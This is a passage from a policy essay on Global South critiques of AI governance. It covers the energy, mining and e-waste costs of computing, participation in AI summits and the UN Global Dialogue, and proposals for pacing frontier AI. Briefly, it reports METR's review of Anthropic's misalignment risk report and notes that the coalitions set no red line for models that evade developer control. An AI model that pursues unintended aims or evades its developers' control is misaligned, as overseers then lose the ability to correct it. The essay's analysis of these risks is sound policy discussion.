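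The claim that efficiency will not shrink the footprint fits the present boom but does not always hold. A 2020 study in *Science* by Eric Masanet and colleagues, which Madhavan and Sankar cite, found that data centres' energy use rose by only about 6 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while their computing work grew more than sixfold. Efficiency gains nearly offset the growth in demand then because demand grew more slowly than it does now, and they could do so again if the AI market slowed.

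AI could also save energy outside data centres. The IEA estimates that known uses could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers to adoption. That is several times what data centres are likely to use. But the IEA also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which might cancel the saving. In its analysis, energy policies and changes in energy technology affect demand much more than that extra growth would.

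Peña's remedy is degrowth, a planned and fair reduction in the material and energy that economies consume. Its supporters hold that quality of life can improve while national income falls. Degrowth is difficult to combine with new AI infrastructure in the South, which coalitions that share much of Peña's outlook demand. The two are compatible only if rich countries cut their use by more than poorer countries add, and Peña does not work out in the chapter who would cut what.

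### Lithium and other metals

In GISWatch's *White gold, digital destruction*, Danae Tapia and Paz Peña describe lithium mining in the salt flats of Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, focusing on Chile's Salar de Atacama. Mining companies pump salty water from under the desert into ponds, where the sun evaporates it and leaves lithium salts behind. They also use scarce fresh water to clean machinery. A council representing 18 Indigenous communities says rivers, wetlands and meadows have dried up over a decade, and in the village of Peine the water goes off at night.

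People in the Atacama clearly lack water, but lithium mining's share of the shortage is harder to determine. The region is also in drought, and copper mines have pumped groundwater from the same basin. Tapia and Peña say lithium mining has played "a significant role", but they do not quantify it.

They also blame the wrong industry for most of the harm from lithium mining. They hold "the tech industry" responsible for an "ecocide", yet they quote the researcher Bárbara Jerez, who calls electric cars the main current use of lithium. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours and a typical electric car battery about 60,000, so one car needs roughly as much lithium as 4,000 phones. The 1.2 billion or so smartphones sold each year therefore need about as much as 300,000 cars. People bought more than 17 million electric cars in 2024, including plug-in hybrids, which have smaller batteries.

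Data centres add to demand for batteries because AI makes their power use swing sharply, and batteries smooth the swings. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. Even on the generous assumption that all of it is lithium and can run for four hours, it would hold about as much energy as 1.7 million electric car batteries. That is about a tenth of the number of electric cars sold in one year, and companies will install the storage over several years.

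Tapia and Peña's broader complaint, that making "green" products for other people harms Indigenous communities, is stronger than their complaint about computing. But it doesn't fit the whole lithium trade, because the largest producer is Australia, a rich country.

Tantalum connects mining to computing more directly, since electronics makers depend on it. Nobrega and Varon found 13 companies in Brazil among the supply-chain smelters listed in the "conflict minerals" report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed for 2019. One of them, Mineração Taboca, runs the Pitinga mine in the Amazon, which produces tin and tantalum. A Brazilian research group says the company mines on the land of the Waimiri-Atroari people.

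GISWatch goes too far in saying that Google itself "extracts minerals causing deforestation". A smelter's name on the list does not show which mine its metal came from or how much of it reached Google's products. Alphabet admitted that it could not verify the origin of all its minerals. US law required it to ask only about the Democratic Republic of Congo and neighbouring countries, so a company could comply fully without learning anything about Pitinga.

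### Electronic waste

According to Madhavan and Sankar, the world threw away about 54 million tonnes of electrical and electronic equipment in 2019. Computers, phones and similar devices made up a quarter to 30 per cent of it, and the rest included fridges and washing machines. Formal recyclers collected 17.4 per cent of the waste worldwide, 42.5 per cent in Europe and 0.9 per cent in Africa. These figures leave out informal recyclers, who handle most of the waste in India and often have no protection from the toxic materials inside the devices.

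By 2022, global e-waste had reached 62 million tonnes and the formal recycling rate had risen to 22.3 per cent, according to the UN-backed *Global E-waste Monitor*. The amount not formally recycled still grew, from about 44 million to 48 million tonnes.

AI's share of electronic waste is small so far. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024 that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of it over the decade to 2030. Phones are a bigger problem. Madhavan and Sankar report that 85 to 95 per cent of a smartphone's emissions come from making it, and that people keep one for about two years. They support the right-to-repair movement because longer use would cut both emissions and waste, but they want limits on who may handle hazardous parts.

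### Where the costs fall

Different burdens of computing fall on different countries. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA calculated that the US used 45 per cent of the world's data centre electricity in 2024, China 25 per cent and Europe 15 per cent. Strained grids and noisy sites are therefore mainly a problem for rich countries and China. The IEA also says that data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight but can lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers then share the fixed costs.

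Mining and informal recycling harm many people in poorer countries who will never own the devices. Climate change harms everyone, and poor countries have less money to adapt, but data centres cause only a small part of it. A family in Virginia whose electricity bill rises because of a data centre may also gain little from AI. Santos defines the South to include excluded people anywhere, so such a family might count as part of it if it is poor enough.

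The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), in which five coalitions respond to the UN's July talks on AI, does not make these distinctions. It says the effects of mineral extraction, "large-scale energy consumption" and exploitative labour fall disproportionately on developing countries, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible for some minerals and for labour, but the IEA's figures are evidence against it for energy.

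### The demands of 2026

The five coalitions want mandatory assessments of environmental and human rights risks along the whole AI supply chain, with affected communities taking part. They also ask for public disclosure and measurements that are comparable across countries.

Disclosure is the easiest of these to defend. The IEA, whose members are mostly rich governments, also wants technology companies to report their energy use more systematically. Companies may object that the figures would reveal their plans to competitors, but regulators could publish annual totals for each site after a delay. The totals should cover both water and electricity, because a company could otherwise improve the figure it reports by using more of the other resource. Air cooling, for example, saves water but uses more electricity.

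Assessments along the whole supply chain would fill the gap that Alphabet's report exposed, because a company would have to ask about Pitinga as well as Congo. They would be expensive, since smelters mix metal from many mines and a chip passes through several countries. A sensible rule might start with the few metals and places where the risk is greatest. Judging by the Santiago case, communities would also need a right to challenge a bad assessment in court.

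In their own statement, which CIPESA published, two of the coalitions ask governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to AI. The phrase comes from environmental law. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed that all countries should protect the climate but that developed countries should take the lead. They had emitted most of the greenhouse gases and had more money and technology to deal with the problem. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol therefore set binding emissions limits only for developed countries. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country makes its own pledge, and developed countries must also provide finance to poorer ones.

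The argument from ability to pay is easy to extend to AI, because rich countries can afford to help fund the infrastructure that the coalitions want in the South.

The argument from past contribution transfers less well. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever someone emits it, so governments can add up each country's share. They have no common unit for adding a dry well in Chile to the underpayment of a content moderator in Kenya. The coalitions instead base their case on trade, tax and intellectual property rules that they say move wealth from South to North. Trade law is a closer model for that complaint because World Trade Organization agreements already give developing countries longer deadlines and lighter obligations.

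The climate convention names the countries with the heaviest duties, and China is not among them. If governments copied that list for AI, they would excuse China from those duties, even though it is home to some of the corporations that the coalitions accuse of dominating the field. Governments could instead set contributions in proportion to each country's AI computing power. The US and China would then pay the most, so the scheme would need the consent of both.

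## Who takes part in decisions on AI governance and safety

Governments would have to negotiate any scheme that charges the US and China the most, and APC also criticises how they run negotiations. In April 2026, APC and 31 other organisations, including ARTICLE 19 and IT for Change, wrote to the two diplomats preparing the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their letter, *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes participation as a human right in itself and as a source of legitimacy for decisions. "Multistakeholder" is the UN's term for talks that include companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

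### The exclusion argument

The argument rests on the letter's principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Critics claim that a few rich countries and companies provide the evidence and set the agenda. Marda wrote in GISWatch in 2019 that the South was not part of the evidence base for AI governance, and that its concerns came in afterwards, if at all.

According to the critics, who takes part in decisions affects which risks are considered. The AI Now Institute complains that the formal commitments from the international AI summits cover "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and neglect labour, competition and children's safety. The critics conclude that the rules miss real harms and lack legitimacy. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance write in a joint statement published by CIPESA that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy".

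Figures from the UN's advisory body on AI give some support to the claim about the agenda. In its final report of September 2024, the body looked at seven international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US took part in all seven. Another 118 countries, most of them in the South, took part in none.

Membership is a crude measure of power, because only people who can change or block a text have power over it. A delegate can have a badge but no chance to speak, or can speak for three minutes after officials have already settled the text.

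Either conclusion can also be true without the other, because whether rules miss harms depends on what information reaches the people who write them, while their legitimacy depends, at least on this argument, on who had power over them. A small group of experts could spot a harm that 193 governments overlooked, and a rule could protect people well even though nobody had asked them.

### APC and frontier AI

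APC has rarely referred by name to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its general statement on AI does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risk, and neither does *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), APC's feedback on the UN advisory body's interim report of the same name.

Some ideas in the feedback would be familiar to frontier safety researchers. APC wrote that "risky development beyond a pre-defined threshold should be halted", suggested licensing as one tool, and wanted safety to take precedence over profit. It did not propose what to measure, where to set the threshold or who would enforce it. It was also wary of a new UN body for AI because it feared more bureaucracy and limited funding, and it thought existing bodies could take on some of the work.

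Marda was more dismissive in 2019, listing both "superintelligent systems treating humans like 'housecats'" and the belief that AI can solve complex social problems among popular stories that lack nuance. Marda's source for the housecats example was a newspaper article about Elon Musk's view that people must become cyborgs to stay relevant, so it was fair to describe that story as lacking nuance.

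In October 2026 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

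The complaint about who supplies the evidence fits this kind of work well, though Marda's charge of missing nuance does not. METR saw examples omitted from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator in Nairobi or Madrid could not have checked that from the published text.

The political criticism of frontier safety comes mainly from coalitions. In its May 2026 submission to the UN, the Global Digital Justice Forum writes that debates on AI safety "tend to be dominated by a pro-industry approach". It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for growing evidence of harm, and objects that companies' safety commitments are voluntary. The Forum wants mandatory risk assessments before anyone deploys a high-risk system, and audits afterwards. METR's review gives the Forum's position some support, since a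 company's own assessment turned out to be a weak basis for confidence.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government called the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to agree on next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI" (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Some scientists feared such systems could threaten humanity's existence (Kinnard, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, 2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria were among them, so poorer governments shared the concern about frontier AI, although a rich one had chosen the subject. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, technology companies made voluntary safety commitments.

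In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, with participants from more than 100 countries, according to a summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The Paraguayan organisation TEDIC sent its director and reports in *AI Action Summit* that the African Union had a notable presence but that Latin America was largely absent. Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica attended but had little effect on the agenda. Six Latin American countries, including Brazil and Chile, still signed the final declaration on the first day.

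TEDIC also complained that safety "took a backseat" in Paris, and ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* (2025) warned of a shift towards deregulation. This complicates the claim that attention to frontier AI distracts from other harms, because the Paris summit moved away from frontier safety and the critics thought that human rights did badly there too.

India held the next summit, on "Impact", in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first in the global South. Jamila Venturini and J. Carlos Lara of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, attended and wrote a critical column, which APC published that March. Derechos Digitales' *AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes hundreds of signs with the motto "Welfare for all, happiness of all" beside a photograph of Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Companies exhibited military and surveillance systems next to "educational" versions of commercial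 chatbots. Eighty-nine countries adopted the final declaration, which consisted of voluntary commitments. Venturini and Lara found no mention of human rights in the summit's results.

The Association for Progressive Communications points out that the Indian government spoke of technological independence while welcoming investments from large foreign companies and deals to put those companies' AI assistants into universities. Countries that adopt such tools do not control the tools' design or terms of use.

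Venturini and Lara concede that the summit brought some gains. China and the US both signed the declaration, which referred to the UN's work on AI and to respect for national sovereignty. Southern governments could also use the summit to sign technology agreements with one another, and Southern campaigners could use it to coordinate.

The Global Network Initiative saw more progress. Its *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) praises the summit's wider and more diverse range of participants. The Initiative and an Indian research centre brought almost 50 academics and civil society leaders, most or all from the South, and held two full-day events. Although the Initiative was praising a summit where it had organised events, its account is good evidence that more people from the South were present. Venturini and Lara also spoke at side events, and found the gap between those debates and the declaration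 "alarming".

Hosting the summit gave power to the Indian government, which put together the agenda, but much less to Indians who object to surveillance, or to Kenyans and Paraguayans. The AI Now Institute pointed out before the summit that India exports software platforms to other Southern countries, so it has commercial interests that its neighbours may not share.

Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics about the term "Global South" for *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* and found similar doubts. A South African interviewee said of China that "their Global South and our Global South is not the same". A Black Brazilian said the term can end up representing white elites in São Paulo or Cape Town, while lower castes in India often have more in common with Black Brazilians. An Ethiopian researcher complained of being invited as a token to talk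 about "Global South stuff" rather than as an expert.

The interviews show how representation can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. All 20 interviewees spoke English, 15 had doctorates and only one worked in government, so they were themselves closer to an elite than to the people whom AI systems score.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue partly to include the countries that smaller forums had left out. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and UN secretary-general António Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

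Not every country seems to have attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that all 193 UN members took part. But CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports 163 country delegations among more than 3,000 participants. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports only 2,200 participants, from over 100 countries.

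If the figure of 163 is right, the Dialogue greatly widened attendance. Only 75 UN members had taken part in any of the seven initiatives that the advisory body studied. Even if all 75 came to Geneva, at least 88 delegations came from the 118 countries outside those initiatives. But the meeting ended in a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, so attending gave countries little power.

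APC took part in the preparations through two coalitions. It and 24 other organisations wrote the Global Digital Rights Coalition's May submission, according to Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026). In it, the coalition asks for a permanent agenda item on human rights and gender equality, and for recommendations on which uses of AI to prohibit (Global Digital Rights Coalition, 2026).

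APC is linked to the July joint statement less directly, through its membership of the Global Digital Justice Forum, which has 45 member organisations, according to CADE. The Forum issued the statement with the Global South Alliance, a separate network of 26. The claim that the AI order lacks legitimacy is therefore the coalitions' wording, and APC might not put it so strongly itself.

APC's allies have not always agreed about companies' role in policy talks. In its April 2023 *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, the Global Digital Justice Forum rejected talks in which companies take part on an "equal footing" with governments, saying this model had given large technology firms "an illegitimate seat at the policy table". APC was not among the members the Forum named then. In the 2026 letter, APC and the other signatories ask for at least half of the speaking time to go to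 "non-governmental stakeholders", a group that includes companies. IT for Change, which runs the Forum's secretariat, also signed the letter.

The positions are compatible if companies may speak but not decide. The rule in the letter would still let Google and Microsoft use time presumably meant for campaigners and affected communities. A separate minimum for civil society would fix that.

In the Global Network Initiative's read-out report on the meeting, the five coalitions write that women and Indigenous Peoples were "insufficiently represented" and that governments had few direct exchanges with other participants. They give no numbers for either problem. Their requests also suggest practical problems. They want speakers to get confirmation of their place and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and they want people who attend but never get the floor to have a way to contribute.

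They also ask for help with visas, which will matter more for the second Dialogue. The UN has announced that it is due to take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and campaigners from most Southern countries will need US visas to attend.

One request in the April letter is for the UN to publish reports that explain how it dealt with each contribution and where participants disagreed. Such reports would do more for campaigners' influence than extra speaking time, because campaigners could use them to show that officials had ignored their contributions, which is difficult with only a general summary.

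### Red lines

A "red line" in these debates is a use of AI that governments should prohibit outright. A moratorium, which APC requested for high-risk systems in 2025, would last only until safeguards exist. In the joint statement, the Forum and the Alliance call for a worldwide moratorium on AI that seriously endangers human rights. Their examples are spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and remote biometric recognition, such as identifying faces in a crowd.

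The five coalitions' list, which they call illustrative, overlaps with this one and adds manipulative design. It also includes AI systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Both coalitions that APC belongs to helped write the list, and these threats are one of the main concerns of frontier safety researchers, so the two agendas overlap.

But the weapons item would work differently from the rest. The coalitions want to use human rights law to decide what to ban, by asking whether a use has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A court can apply that test to police cameras in a particular city. The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model that helps a student with chemistry might also help someone make a nerve agent. Before such a model is released, a regulator would need to know how much more an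 attacker could do with it than with textbooks and a search engine. Finding out takes weapons specialists and access to the unreleased model.

The coalitions urge governments to move "beyond technical safety" and include social audits and gender impact assessments. Enforcing the coalitions' own red line would still require a lot of technical safety work.

The overlap is weaker on loss of control. The coalitions want humans to keep meaningful oversight, and they warn that risks grow as AI systems act more independently. But their list has no red line for a model that evades its developers' control, a danger that makes misalignment a concern. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussions after the Dialogue did propose a "principle of controllability".

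### Objections to wider participation

A pandemic engineered with AI's help would spread beyond the countries that build AI. By the letter's principle, everyone can therefore claim a say in how companies control that risk. But people in Lagos also benefit from controls that work, even if Americans write them. They could be better off with an effective rule from a small group than an ineffective one from the whole UN.

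This objection is weaker where controls have drawbacks. A delay in releasing a medical model might do much more harm in Accra than in Boston, and a small group of rich countries could easily overlook the difference.

Governments are also imperfect representatives. Salta's platform and Andhra Pradesh's drop-out model were both state projects. Uganda confirmed in 2019 that it used facial recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei, according to a *Financial Times* report that Marda cites. Giving such governments more power could make a moratorium on remote biometric recognition less likely. The coalitions would address this by giving civil society its own role, but civil society organisations are unelected and can have elites of their own.

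Another worry is that more participants make agreement slower and weaker. The summits offer only mixed evidence for this. Neither the 89 countries in New Delhi nor the 28 at Bletchley agreed on anything binding. Leaving out Paraguay did not stop the US and the UK from refusing to sign the declaration in Paris. The unwillingness of powerful states seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the number of small ones. A binding treaty among 193 governments would still probably take years.

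### Who sets the pace of frontier AI

In November 2026 the leaders of two American companies proposed ways to control how fast frontier AI advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

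OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

This is close to the threshold that APC suggested in 2024, and differs mainly in who would choose it. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. So two companies that the limits would apply to were publicly debating how to define them.

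The critics' claim about who sets the agenda looks strong here, because the companies hold most of the evidence and made the proposals. Amodei's version would at least move some decisions to a government, but for Anthropic and OpenAI that means the US government. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", where an industry bends rules to its own benefit. Sacks is not an ally of APC, but his suspicion is similar to APC's.

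The proposals' authorship does not show that they are bad. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants binding rules, and outside testing and a power to block training are much closer to those than the Seoul commitments were. These measures would not help an underpaid content moderator or a girl in Salta's database, but labour and data protection law could, without any agreement on frontier AI.

One reason not to wait for worldwide consent is that frontier models can change a great deal between two annual meetings in Geneva and New York. The US could impose limits first and still give other countries a real part in reviewing them. For example, some of the evaluators inside the companies could come from other countries, see evidence that the public does not, and have the right to publish their disagreements. They would have no veto, but the governments of countries such as Kenya and Spain would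 no longer depend on the companies' own account of the risk.
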